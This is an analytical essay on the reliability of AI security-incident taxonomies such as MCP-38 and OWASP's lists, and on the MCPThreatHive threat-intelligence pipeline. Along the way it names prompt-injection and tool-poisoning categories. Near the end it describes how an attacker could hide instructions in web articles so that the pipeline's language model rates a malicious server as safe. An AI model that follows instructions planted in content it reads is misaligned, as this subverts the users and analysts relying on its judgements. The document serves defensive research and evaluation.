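Another approach treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculates a kappa for each. This is more informative, but the raw percentage of agreement becomes almost meaningless. Suppose two coders each give an incident two of the 38 codes in MCP-38, and none of the codes match. They still agree that the other 34 codes don't apply, so their agreement across the 38 questions is 89%.

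### Agreement on five incidents and on twenty

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024, since revised) developed a scheme for reporting security incidents in AI systems in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. They interviewed twelve experts about what a report should contain. Two of the researchers then tried the scheme on 16 incidents and changed several questions as a result.

Three people who had worked on the scheme used the improved version to tag five incidents. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 across the incidents, with a mean of 0.71, which Bieringer and colleagues describe as good agreement. The coders disagreed most about whether an incident could recur in other AI systems and about how to classify harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. The result is encouraging for a pilot, but five incidents are very few, and people who had not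 worked on the scheme would probably agree less.

They also tried ChatGPT, whose agreement with the human coders was around 0.55, and concluded that language models should only support human annotation. ChatGPT's agreement may have been lower partly because the humans knew the scheme better, having discussed it for months. The result is also a poor guide to current models because it comes from an older version of ChatGPT.

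The scheme doesn't cover AI agents, so none of these figures apply to them directly, but its successors may cover them. In late 2025 the European standards body ETSI selected the proposal as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. In early 2026 the team began collecting feedback from another 20 experts to adapt the scheme to agents. This work includes coding the agentic incidents that OWASP lists.

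*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes, including infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance. Bajaj reports that an outside engineer labelled 20 incidents using only the definitions and incident descriptions, and matched Bajaj's label every time. Kappa was therefore 1.00, with chance agreement at 0.21.

Giving the engineer no examples and no access to the existing labels was good practice. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a paper on similar failures, which Bajaj cites, so the engineer was an outsider but already knew the subject well.

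Even with 20 matches out of 20, the overall rate of agreement is uncertain. If the 20 incidents were a random sample, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Kappa would then be about (0.86 − 0.21) / 0.79 = 0.82, which is still high.

The results for individual classes are far less certain. The 20 incidents cover five of the six classes, with about four incidents each. By the same calculation, a class with four matches out of four could still have a disagreement rate of up to 53%. The sixth class, operational failures, had no real incidents to test.

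The test also covered only the failure class. Bajaj's main empirical finding is that 19 of 36 public incidents were "silent", meaning no monitoring alert revealed them. That finding depends on a different label for how detectable each failure was, which Bajaj assigned alone.

Ranganathan and colleagues relabelled 31 of their 156 incidents and report a kappa of 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00) and raw agreement of about 90%. These two figures are inconsistent. With four categories, chance agreement can't be much below 0.25, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of at most about 0.87. Chance agreement was probably nearer 0.42, because about 60% of their incidents were assigned to one root cause and 20% to another. In that case, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.83, whereas 29 matches out of 31 (94%) would give the published 0.89. Either kappa indicates good agreement, but the discrepancy is another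 reason to publish the full table of labels.

### Causes are harder to label than harms

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed a child or plausibly could have. Two team members labelled the incidents independently, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 before the two discussed their differences.

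Jiao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but can also handle more than two coders and missing labels. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (the mechanism most directly involved). Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag on whether an unconfirmed harm was plausible. By the usual convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so they treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

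With a sample of 150, the gap between 0.73 and 0.67 could be partly due to chance. But there is good reason to expect a gap, because news reports usually describe who was harmed and how, and often leave the cause unclear. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They chose the detector's unreliability as the primary failure mode. They also note that no human had confirmed the alarm before the police responded, and another coder could reasonably call the lack of confirmation the main failure.

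Their coders found some boundaries particularly difficult, such as the one between improper and malicious use. Agent taxonomies have similar boundaries. AIR, for instance, has to separate attacks from cases where no attacker supplied input.

This matters for MCP-38 because its categories mostly describe mechanisms. Coders would have to decide, for example, whether hidden instructions arrived in a tool's description or in another field, and public reports often omit this detail. I therefore expect agreement on the 38 categories to be closer to Jiao and colleagues' result for failure modes than to their result for harms, and perhaps lower, because there are so many categories.

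### A reviewer who can see the labels

In AIR, one curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records, compared with at most 150 incidents in the samples behind the agreement figures above. Because the second person could see the existing labels, Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure.

If reviewers can see the codes already assigned to an incident, a high rate of approval could mean that the definitions are clear, or that the reviewers tended to accept whatever was there. For example, a reviewer who sees ASI01 and ASI02 on the GitHub record will ask whether those codes are defensible, and will approve them because they are. Given a blank form, the same reviewer might have written ASI04, which would have counted as a disagreement.

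The review is still useful for catching omissions, typing errors and indefensible labels. As a partial substitute for an agreement figure, Kumar and colleagues also marked 113 records in which it is debatable whether the agent itself acted, then checked how much these could change a result. Among the 380 records coded as the agent acting, 33% involve realised harm. Leaving out the debatable records gives 32%, and reassigning them to move the figure as far as possible in each direction gives a low of 27% and a high of 42%.

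This is a good way to show whether a disputed label matters, but it includes only the disputes the coders noticed. A new person would find others, with little effort, by coding a random 100 records without seeing the existing labels.

### What high agreement can't show

Coders can agree because they follow the same rule, even if the rule is a poor one. When a failure at Microsoft had several contributing factors, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. That rule is easy to follow, so it should raise agreement. But the label then depends on the order in which the summary lists the factors, and the first one may not be the most important cause.

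Agreement also doesn't show that two categories have different causes. Shen and colleagues define MCP-12 and MCP-20 so similarly in their summary table that careful coders might attach both to every poisoned document. The coders would then agree perfectly, even though the list counted one threat twice. In Sotiropoulos's slides, the explanation of how ASI08 (cascading failures) works is almost identical to the one for ASI06 (memory and context poisoning), probably because of a copying mistake. Coders given that text as their definitions would have little basis for separating the two.

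Agreement between coders also does not show that a list of categories is complete. If the form has no "none fits" option, two coders may both put a new kind of failure in the nearest category, and their agreement would hide the missing category.

Two of Bajaj's ambiguous cases show that coders can agree even when an incident fits more than one class. In both, a model invented legal advice or citations. Each incident fit the class for model failures by its mechanism and the class for safety and compliance by its consequence. Both coders classified by consequence, so they agreed. Another pair might have classified by mechanism and agreed just as well, which would have put both incidents under model failures.

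Low agreement can result from the incident reports rather than the taxonomy. Jiao and colleagues found that the reports on 112 of their 1,331 incidents didn't support any category of harm to the individual child, a problem that rewording the categories wouldn't fix.

### Numbers that change their meaning

Even when coders agree perfectly, later readers can't use their labels if the category numbers change meaning. OWASP numbers its LLM list by rank, so a new ranking gives old numbers to different risks. The table compares the 2025 numbering in Sotiropoulos's slides with the 2026 order reported by SC Media.

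| Number | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
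| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Eight of the ten risk numbers changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. MCP-38's cross-mapping has 44 links to the 2025 edition, and 33 of them would point to the wrong risk if a reader used the 2026 list. For example, MCP-10 (tool description poisoning) would appear under excessive agency. Adding the year to each code prevents this.

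Kumar and colleagues give each AIR record a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit deletion, and never reuse one. Two borderline records that they later tagged as not involving AI have kept their numbers. The classification codes are separate, so they can change while the record's number stays the same. Software flaws are handled in the same way, with individual flaws listed in CVE and types of flaw in CWE.

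When several groups extend one list, they can also give different threats the same number. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a playbook for analysing agent systems layer by layer, starts with OWASP's earlier threats T1 to T15 and adds its own up to T47. It reserves T26 and T27 for future threats, so the list contains 45. The playbook warns that OWASP's numbering may diverge from its own and asks readers to state where T16 to T47 come from. If OWASP publishes a different T16, reports that cite "T16" without a source will be ambiguous. A separate prefix would have avoided this problem, and the playbook recommends one, such as ORG-T1, to organisations that discover new threats.

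Threat names are no more reliable than threat numbers. In Sotiropoulos's slides, ASI01 is "Agent Goal Hijack" in one place and "Agent Behavior Hijack" in another. MAESTRO has an entry titled "Tool Description Poisoning (Rug Pull)", which combines the names of MCP-10 and MCP-16. Its description matches MCP-16, so someone who searched for the first half of the title would pick the wrong threat.

Splitting a category can create a false trend. MCP-14 covers two different attacks involving a malicious server and a trusted tool. Suppose a registry has 20 records of MCP-14 in one year. A new version of the list then moves one of the attacks to MCP-39, and the next year the registry has 12 records in each category. MCP-14 appears to have fallen by 40%, although the two attacks together rose by 20%.

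Merging categories also causes trouble when a record can have more than one. If 30 records have MCP-12 and 50 have MCP-20, including 25 that have both, the merged category has 55 records, not 80. Someone with only the yearly totals for each category couldn't calculate the merged count.

When a category's meaning changes, maintainers usually retire its number, give the new categories new numbers, and publish a list showing which categories replaced which. To measure a trend across versions, someone also has to label a sample of incidents under both. Agreement between coders has to be measured again too, because merging two categories that coders confuse raises kappa even if the coders haven't become better at reading reports.

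### A minimal study for 38 categories

Shen and colleagues have also built MCPThreatHive, software that uses the MCP-38 categories for automated classification, so any inconsistency in the categories can carry over into its output. A small study could find most of the problems:

1. **Fix the rules.** Choose one version of the list and write down the minimum evidence for each category, as AIR does for the OWASP codes. Publish these rules, along with the level of agreement that would count as good enough, before anyone labels an incident.
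2. **Draw incidents the list has not seen.** Take a random sample of 200 MCP-related cases that became public after March 2026, when MCP-38 appeared. There may not be enough incidents with realised harm, so the sample could include demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures, with a label for each type.
3. **Use independent coders.** Recruit at least two people with security experience who did not work on the list. Let them practise on 20 other cases, then give them the same source documents and have them work separately, without seeing any existing labels.
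4. **Let them reject the list.** Provide one option for "none fits" and another for "too little information". A case with a clear mechanism and no category points to a gap in the list, while a vague case points to a gap in the reporting.
5. **Report every category separately.** For each one, publish how often each coder used it, how often both did, and kappa with an interval. Publish the individual labels too.

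Two coders would need about 100 hours in total to code 200 cases at 15 minutes per case. Their estimate of coverage would be reasonably precise. If they agreed that no category fitted 10 of the cases, the estimate would be 5% misfits, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%.

The results for individual categories would be less precise. With two codes per case, each category would appear about ten times on average, but a few common ones would probably account for most of the codes. Any category with fewer than ten cases should be reported as untested, and researchers could then search for more examples of it. An overall kappa would hide this problem, since good agreement on prompt injection could outweigh disagreement on 20 rare threats.

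The per-category results would also show where to change the list. Suppose each coder assigned MCP-12 to 20 of the 200 cases, but they agreed on only eight. Raw agreement on that category would be 88%, but kappa would be only 0.33. If the second coder had assigned MCP-20 to most of the first coder's other 12 MCP-12 cases, and merging the two categories raised kappa to 0.80, the boundary between them would be the likely problem. Shen and colleagues could then merge the categories or write a clearer rule for separating them. They would need to test the change on new incidents, because a definition adjusted to fit the first 200 cases would probably do well on those same cases.

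## Automated threat intelligence built on a numbered taxonomy

Threat intelligence is the work of collecting, analysing and sharing information about attacks so that organisations can anticipate, detect and respond to them. There is far too much material for people to read. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which organisations received an average of 60,000 security blog posts a month. Companies therefore use software to gather reports, pick out the relevant ones and label them.

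The software needs fixed labels because different writers describe the same attack in different words. One company might write "tool poisoning", another "malicious tool metadata", and a third might describe what happened without naming it. If all three reports are labelled MCP-10, an analyst can find them with one search, count them and look up the recommended defences. Security teams already use ATT&CK this way, labelling phishing as T1566 whatever the writer calls it. People rarely keep up such labelling by hand when it is optional. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports in the AI Incident Database contain only the core facts, and that the optional taxonomy fields are filled in inconsistently.

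### Two claims in one phrase

Shen and colleagues write that MCP-38 provides the "definitional and empirical foundation" for automated threat intelligence platforms. A list could provide a definitional foundation without an empirical one, or the reverse.

MCP-38 is usable as a set of definitions because a program can store its 38 stable numbers, each with a description, examples, remedies and links to other frameworks. Its main weakness is that categories such as MCP-12 and MCP-20 overlap, so two programs could follow the list correctly and still assign different numbers to the same threat.

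The empirical half of the claim has much less support. Only 18 of the 38 threats have a CVE or a demonstrated attack among their cited sources, and Shen and colleagues report no test of whether people or software can recognise the categories in real reports. A platform also needs to know how common each threat is and how often its labels are wrong, and showing that an attack works establishes neither.

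### From a web search to a knowledge graph

A month after MCP-38, the same team released MCPThreatHive, an open-source platform that applies the list automatically. As Shen and colleagues describe it, an article passes through these stages:

1. **Collection.** The software searches the web through DuckDuckGo. It also reads feeds of new computer-science preprints and three security news sites, the US National Vulnerability Database, and GitHub's security advisories. An AI model gives each item a relevance score.
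2. **Filtering.** Items that pass a threshold of 0.70 go on to analysis. Users can change the threshold.
3. **Classification.** A language model reads the items in batches of three to five. It identifies the phase of the MCP workflow, assigns MCP-38 numbers and a STRIDE category, and estimates several risk factors. It then checks that the risk level in words agrees with the numerical score.
4. **Lookup.** A fixed table converts each MCP-38 number into OWASP codes.
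5. **Storage.** The software merges names that seem to refer to the same thing and adds the results to a knowledge graph, a database that records how threats, tools, CVEs and remedies are connected.
6. **Presentation.** Users see heat maps, threat cards and automatically written risk plans.

Shen and colleagues don't show that the relevance score can be read as a probability, with 70% of the items scored at 0.70 being relevant. They also don't report how many items the filter discards or how many of those it should have kept. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models on 350 threat reports and found the models inconsistent and overconfident. A model with those faults might give the same article 0.68 on one day and 0.72 on another, and the platform would analyse it only on the second day.

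The classification stage can also lose data unnoticed. When the model's output is cut off, the software closes the open brackets or recovers whatever fields it can recognise. This is sensible, but a record that has lost its second threat number may look the same as one that never had one.

The lookup is the most predictable part of the pipeline. Shen and colleagues write that it eliminates the risk of invented framework assignments. It does prevent the model from producing a code that doesn't exist, such as LLM11, but it can't detect an incorrect MCP-38 number in its input.

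### Searching for what the list already contains

The platform uses a language model to turn the threats in the MCP-38 taxonomy into web search queries at several levels of detail, from "MCP security vulnerabilities" to "MCP tool description poisoning in Claude Desktop". If a query returns too few results, the software broadens it and searches again.

This is a good way to find more material on the 38 threats, but it makes a missing threat hard to notice. If attackers develop a method that MCP-38 doesn't describe, no specific query will target it, so articles about it have to come through a broad query or one of the feeds. If one does, the model has to assign it numbers from MCP-01 to MCP-38, and the paper mentions no "none of these" option. The article will probably end up in the nearest category, and the dashboard will show every new report as fitting the taxonomy.

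The queries can also distort the counts. Suppose the software runs five searches for each category and keeps ten results from each search. It will collect 50 results per category, 1,900 in total, however common or rare the threats are. Relaxing the queries makes this worse, because a threat with only three real articles still gets 50 results, most of them about something else. The relevance filter would remove some of these, but the remaining counts would still depend heavily on how the searches were set up.

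The feeds, the vulnerability database and GitHub's advisories reduce the problem, since they publish material without regard to MCP-38. Shen and colleagues also plan to monitor the public directories of MCP servers, partly to detect new types of attack. But a new source doesn't help much if the classifier has no category for a new threat.

One could measure the effect by deleting a known category, such as MCP-16 (the rug pull), from the list and running the platform on a month of material. If the platform still collected articles about rug pulls and marked them as not fitting any category, it could probably detect other missing threats too. It probably couldn't if it missed those articles or filed them under supply chain compromise.

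### When similar names mean different things

The storage stage must merge names that refer to the same thing, or the graph would fill up with duplicates. The software merges exact matches immediately. To compare other names, it breaks each one into overlapping three-character sequences and calculates the Jaccard index of the two sets. It merges names that score 0.75 or more, and uses a language model to judge those between 0.50 and 0.75.

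This works for plurals and small typing errors, but spelling is a poor guide to meaning in this field. "Direct prompt injection" and "indirect prompt injection" share 20 of 22 sequences, a score of 0.91, so the published rule would merge them without querying the model, although MCP-38 lists them as separate threats (MCP-19 and MCP-20). Two CVE numbers that differ only in the last digit, such as CVE-2025-6514 and CVE-2025-6515, would score 0.83. The software may well exempt CVE numbers, but the paper doesn't mention an exemption.

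The rule also fails on the paper's own example. Shen and colleagues write that the language model resolves pairs such as "prompt injection" and "PI attack". These names share no three-character sequence, so their score is 0 and the pair would never reach the model.

False merges matter because people use the graph to trace attack paths. For example, it is meant to help them find all the tools an attacker can reach from a given entry point. If one article links threat A to a file-reading tool and another links threat B to an email tool, wrongly merging A and B may add a path between the tools that nobody has documented.

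### The risk score

MCPThreatHive ranks threats with a formula adapted from DREAD, an older method for scoring software risks:

R = 0.35L + 0.30S + 0.20I + 0.15D

L is the severity of the impact on a seven-level scale, divided by 7. S is the attack's success rate, from 0 to 1. I is how long the effect lasts (0.5 for a brief effect, 0.75 for one session and 1 for longer). D is how easy the attack is to carry out (0.33 if it takes an insider, 0.66 if moderately easy and 1 if trivial).

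The software then multiplies R by 1.20 for attacks that work through the meaning of text, by 1.15 for attacks that chain several tools, and by 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe. It multiplies the result by 10 and caps it at 10. A score of 9 or more is "Critical", and one from 7 up to 9 is "High".

Shen and colleagues score direct prompt injection (MCP-19) as an example, with L = 6/7, S = 0.85, I = 0.75 and D = 1. This gives R = 0.300 + 0.255 + 0.150 + 0.150 = 0.855. The attack works through text, so the score is 0.855 × 1.20 × 10 = 10.26, capped at 10.

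The paper gives no source for the weights or the multipliers. It calls S an "empirical exploitation probability" but doesn't identify the experiment that produced 0.85. In routine use, S may not come from an experiment, because the pipeline uses the language model to assess the risk factors. Organisations can change the weights or replace the formula, which is useful, but the default score is still based on judgements.

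The next table applies the formula to the paper's example (first row) and to variations of it. The last row assumes that the three multipliers can be combined (1.20 × 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.518), which the paper leaves unclear.

| Threat | R | Multiplier | Score before cap | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-19 as published | 0.855 | 1.20 | 10.26 | 10 |
| MCP-19 if half of attempts succeed | 0.750 | 1.20 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
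| MCP-19 if no attempt ever succeeds | 0.600 | 1.20 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
| An ordinary code flaw with the highest severity and lasting effects, S and D as in MCP-19 | 0.955 | 1.00 | 9.55 | 9.55 |
| The worst possible threat | 1.000 | 1.518 | 15.18 | 10 |

The most serious problem is in the third row, where an attack that never works still gets a "High" rating because the formula adds the success rate to the other factors. Multiplying likelihood by impact, as Anbiaee and colleagues do, would give such an attack a score of zero.

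The cap creates ties among the highest-scoring threats. With a multiplier of 1.20, every threat with an R above about 0.83 scores 10, and with all three multipliers the threshold falls to about 0.66. Two threats can therefore both score 10 even if one's uncapped score is about 50% higher than the other's. MCP-19's score would also stay the same if a new defence cut the success rate from 100% to 80%. Sorting by the uncapped score would solve this.

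The multipliers can also reverse the ranking of two threats. The code flaw in the fourth row is at least as bad as MCP-19 on every factor, but it ranks lower because it doesn't work through text. The paper gives no evidence for a 20% bonus, though there may be good reasons to give priority to attacks on agents.

One of the platform's heat maps adds up the scores of all threats in each cell, so near-duplicate categories in the same cell would make that cell look more dangerous.

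### A test on one known incident

Shen and colleagues evaluate the platform in two ways. In one, they compare its features with those of five other tools and find several that only MCPThreatHive has. One of these is coverage of the MCP-38 taxonomy, which had been public for only a month, so the other tools had had little time to add it. A list of features also doesn't show whether any of them works well.

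The other evaluation follows a single case, the GitHub demonstration, through the pipeline. The query "GitHub MCP prompt injection private repository" retrieved a Cybernews article that scored 0.94 for relevance. The model assigned MCP-20 (indirect prompt injection) and MCP-24 (data exfiltration through tool output), which matched the labels experts had given the case.

This shows that the parts of the pipeline can work together, but it was a very easy test. The query already named the attack, so the collection stage didn't have to discover anything. A news article about a well-known prompt injection is also likely to use that term, in which case the model only had to match a phrase to a number. Researchers who test this kind of software usually try to remove such clues. Haque and colleagues, for example, left out reports that mention ATT&CK numbers. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) describes a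 trial in which researchers deleted the table of techniques from a threat report before giving it to GPT-4. The model returned 11 technique numbers, only two of which were in the deleted table.

The OWASP codes in the published trace don't match MCP-38's own cross-mapping either:

| Source of the codes | OWASP LLM list (2025) | OWASP agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-mapping for MCP-20 | LLM01, LLM04 | ASI01, ASI06 |
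| Cross-mapping for MCP-24 | LLM02 | ASI02 |
| Both together | LLM01, LLM02, LLM04 | ASI01, ASI02, ASI06 |
| Published trace | LLM01, LLM02 | ASI01, ASI02 |

A fixed table with these links would have returned six codes, but the trace has four. LLM04 (data and model poisoning) and ASI06 (memory and context poisoning) are missing. The platform may use a different table, or Shen and colleagues may have shortened the output for publication. The four codes may even describe the incident better than all six would. But the lookup is supposed to be the part of the pipeline that can't vary, and the only published example of its output differs from the published table.

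A separate step in the trace identifies a "parasitic chain" of tools in the attack, but the classifier did not assign MCP-17, the category for parasitic tool chains. MCP-38 uses the same incident as evidence for MCP-17.

Even a perfect result on one incident would be very weak evidence of accuracy. By the calculation used above for small samples of coded incidents, one success in one attempt is compatible with an error rate of up to 95%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only one known incident and that precision and recall still need measuring on a larger labelled set. They don't appear to have published such a measurement since.

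### How accurately models label threat reports

Without results for MCP-38, the nearest evidence comes from software that assigns ATT&CK techniques. Researchers usually report precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall, the share of correct labels that the software found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Several studies from 2026 tested this task on different material. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) used single sentences, and Haque and colleagues used whole attack campaigns. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) used sandbox reports, which record what a suspicious file does when it runs on an isolated machine. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) used the technique tags that AI agents attached to the detection rules they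 wrote.

| Study | Test material | Software tested | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports | Seven open models | 0.22 at best, or 0.32 with retrieved definitions |
| Haque and colleagues | 90 reports on three campaigns | 29 methods, old and new | At best 0.79 for the SolarWinds campaign and 0.55 for XZ Utils |
| *A SoK for SoCs* | Sandbox reports with 254 labelled techniques | Three models | About 0.71 |
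| *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* | 50 tasks | Recent models, including Mistral-Large-4 | 0.78 for Mistral-Large-4 |

The range is wide mostly because the tests differ. In Ryan and colleagues' test, each model had to choose from 211 techniques for each sentence. No technique was correct for 795 of the sentences, and two or more were correct for 515. The models were also fairly old and ran in a compressed form. Their mistakes often came from single words. Given a sentence about an attacker who had "staged" ransomware on several machines, one model chose Data Staged, a technique for collecting files before stealing them. The correct answer was Ingress Tool Transfer, which means bringing a tool into the victim's network.

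Haque and colleagues made the task easier by combining the predictions from all the reports on a campaign, so a technique missed in one report could be found in another. This raised F1 by about 26% compared with single reports, and most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports. These results are encouraging for a platform that collects many articles on each incident. But companies most need correct labels when an attack is new, and at that point there may be only one article.

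The score in the last row depends on judges accepting any tag that described the right technique, even if the agent had written the wrong number. For the three GPT-5.6 models, this method gave scores 0.23 to 0.36 higher than the benchmark's own scoring. Marking by meaning is too lenient for a pipeline like MCPThreatHive, which looks up the number in a table, because a nearly correct number can produce entirely wrong codes. It is reasonable when a person will read the result.

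Using several models wouldn't necessarily remove the errors, because a majority vote keeps any mistake that all the models make. In *A SoK for SoCs*, masquerading (making a malicious file look legitimate) was the correct label in 21 reports, and all three models missed it. For ten techniques, every model both overlooked real cases and reported cases that weren't there.

*SoK*, a review by Büchel, Paladini and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, compared existing approaches under the same conditions and found that traditional language-processing methods beat generative models in realistic settings. Models have improved since, so this ranking may no longer hold. The review also found a performance limit across all approaches and suggested further research on ambiguous categories and poor datasets. People find the categories difficult too. Ryan and colleagues' annotators reached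 an average kappa of 0.68 after relabelling the hardest sentences, and 49 of the 114 techniques in their data fell short of 0.70. Where the correct label is debatable, some answers counted as model errors are defensible.

The source material can also cause errors. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the main difficulty is that threat reports are fragmented, inconsistent and change over time. The GitHub case fits this description, since a model given only later retellings could reasonably record it as a real theft.

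Checking a label seems to be easier than choosing one. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), four models judged existing ATT&CK labels, and their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 (weighted kappa). The test had only 25 samples, so this is weak evidence. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea. Its system first extracts a broad set of possible attack behaviours, ties each one to a passage in the report, and then verifies them in a separate step. MCPThreatHive asks the model to check its answer while producing it, which is probably less effective because the model is likely to repeat any misunderstanding.

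These results can't be converted into an accuracy figure for MCP-38. Choosing among 38 categories should be easier than choosing among 211, but several of the 38 overlap, and models have seen far fewer examples of them than of ATT&CK techniques. Until somebody measures the accuracy, it is reasonable to expect a substantial number of wrong labels.

### One wrong label, several wrong results

A wrong MCP-38 number affects everything the platform calculates from it. The right label for an article describing indirect prompt injection is MCP-20. The table shows what the lookup would return if the model chose a neighbouring category instead.

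| Label assigned | OWASP codes returned | Error compared with MCP-20 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-20 Indirect prompt injection | LLM01, LLM04, ASI01, ASI06 | None |
| MCP-12 Resource content poisoning | LLM04, ASI01, ASI06 | One code missing |
| MCP-19 Direct prompt injection | LLM01, ASI01 | Two codes missing |
| MCP-10 Tool description poisoning | LLM03, ASI04 | Four codes missing, two wrong |

It is easy to mistake MCP-20 for MCP-12, and doing so removes the prompt injection code from a clear case of prompt injection. If the case is labeled MCP-10 instead, it becomes a supply chain problem under both OWASP lists. The two classifications match only because both codes come from the same wrong number.

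The label can also change the risk score. If the model labelled the article as supply chain compromise (MCP-26) and therefore didn't treat it as an attack through text, the 1.20 multiplier would not apply. A threat with an R of 0.855 would then score 8.55 instead of 10, and would be rated "High" instead of "Critical".

The risk plan would then include the wrong work. For MCP-10, that would probably be cleaning and reviewing tool descriptions. A company that did this would find nothing wrong in a case like the GitHub one, where the tools were trustworthy and the malicious text was in an issue. Haque and colleagues measured this effect for ATT&CK by comparing the security controls for the predicted techniques with those for the correct ones. The best method led to only 77.1% of the right controls. Up to a third of the misclassifications were between techniques with similar descriptions, so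 many would look plausible in a quick check.

Losses at different stages also compound, so the classifier's accuracy alone would overstate the platform's. As a hypothetical example, if the searches found 80% of the relevant articles, the filter kept 90% of those and the model correctly labelled 70% of the articles kept, the platform would correctly record about half of the relevant articles (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

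### Which uses can tolerate the errors

Classification errors matter least in search. An analyst who looks up MCP-20 and gets ten articles, three of them irrelevant, loses a few minutes. Missing articles are a bigger problem, but the analyst can also search by keyword or look under a neighbouring category.

Triage, which means deciding what people should read first, also works well if somebody then reads it. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a search for flaws in the code of MCP servers. An AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities, and a second agent using the same model removed the obvious mistakes, which left just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to another agent, which cut it by about 80%, to 438. They reviewed those by hand and made the final decisions. The second agent achieved little, since it removed fewer than 15% of the flags. Reviewers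 should occasionally check a random sample of the rejected items, because otherwise they won't learn which real vulnerabilities the software rejects.

Shen and colleagues recommend treating the platform's output as an indicator for a qualified analyst to review before restricting any server. They warn that the platform may mistake legitimate security-testing tools for malicious ones and misread reports that aren't in English. They also suggest that compliance teams use the mappings in reports on a company's security. This is riskier, because an auditor who receives a table of OWASP codes is unlikely to read the articles behind it.

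Labeling errors can badly distort trend counts. The number of labels a model assigns, divided by the correct number, equals its recall divided by its precision. In Ryan and colleagues' test, Gemma 3 12B had a recall of about 0.22 and a precision of about 0.10, so it assigned around 4,500 labels, roughly 2.2 times the 2,028 that annotators had assigned. GPT-OSS 20B, in its best configuration, assigned only around 430. A company that switched from Gemma to GPT-OSS would see its count of attacks fall by about 90% even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

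Counts can mislead even if the software never changes. Suppose a platform reads 1,000 reports a month, finds 70% of those that involve data exfiltration, and wrongly applies the label to 5% of the others. If 100 reports really involve exfiltration, it will count 70 + 45 = 115. If the true number doubles to 200, it will count 140 + 40 = 180, so a rise of 100% will look like one of 57%. If the error rates are known, one can correct the count:

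true number = (count − f × n) / (r − f)

In this formula, n is the number of reports, r is the recall and f is the share of other reports that wrongly get the label. For the second month, (180 − 50) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 200. To use the formula, somebody has to label a random sample by hand, and do so again whenever the model, the prompt or the sources change. The formula corrects for labelling errors but not for reports that the searches missed.

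Automatic blocking is the least suitable use of this threat intelligence. Suppose a company uses 1,000 MCP tools, ten of them malicious, and its software catches 90% of the malicious tools and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It will block nine malicious tools and about 50 safe ones, so roughly five of every six blocked tools will be safe. Employees who lose tools they need will soon look for ways around the system.

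Blocking would also give attackers a reason to manipulate the platform. MCPThreatHive passes text from the open web to a language model, which is the situation MCP-20 describes. An attacker could publish a false report about a competitor's server, or hide an instruction in an article telling the model to rate a malicious server as safe. Honest articles about prompt injection may also mislead the model, since they often quote the malicious text in full. The paper's section on limitations doesn't mention this risk. An analyst who reads the source has a fair chance of noticing the manipulation, but an automatic rule would act on the label before anyone checked the source.
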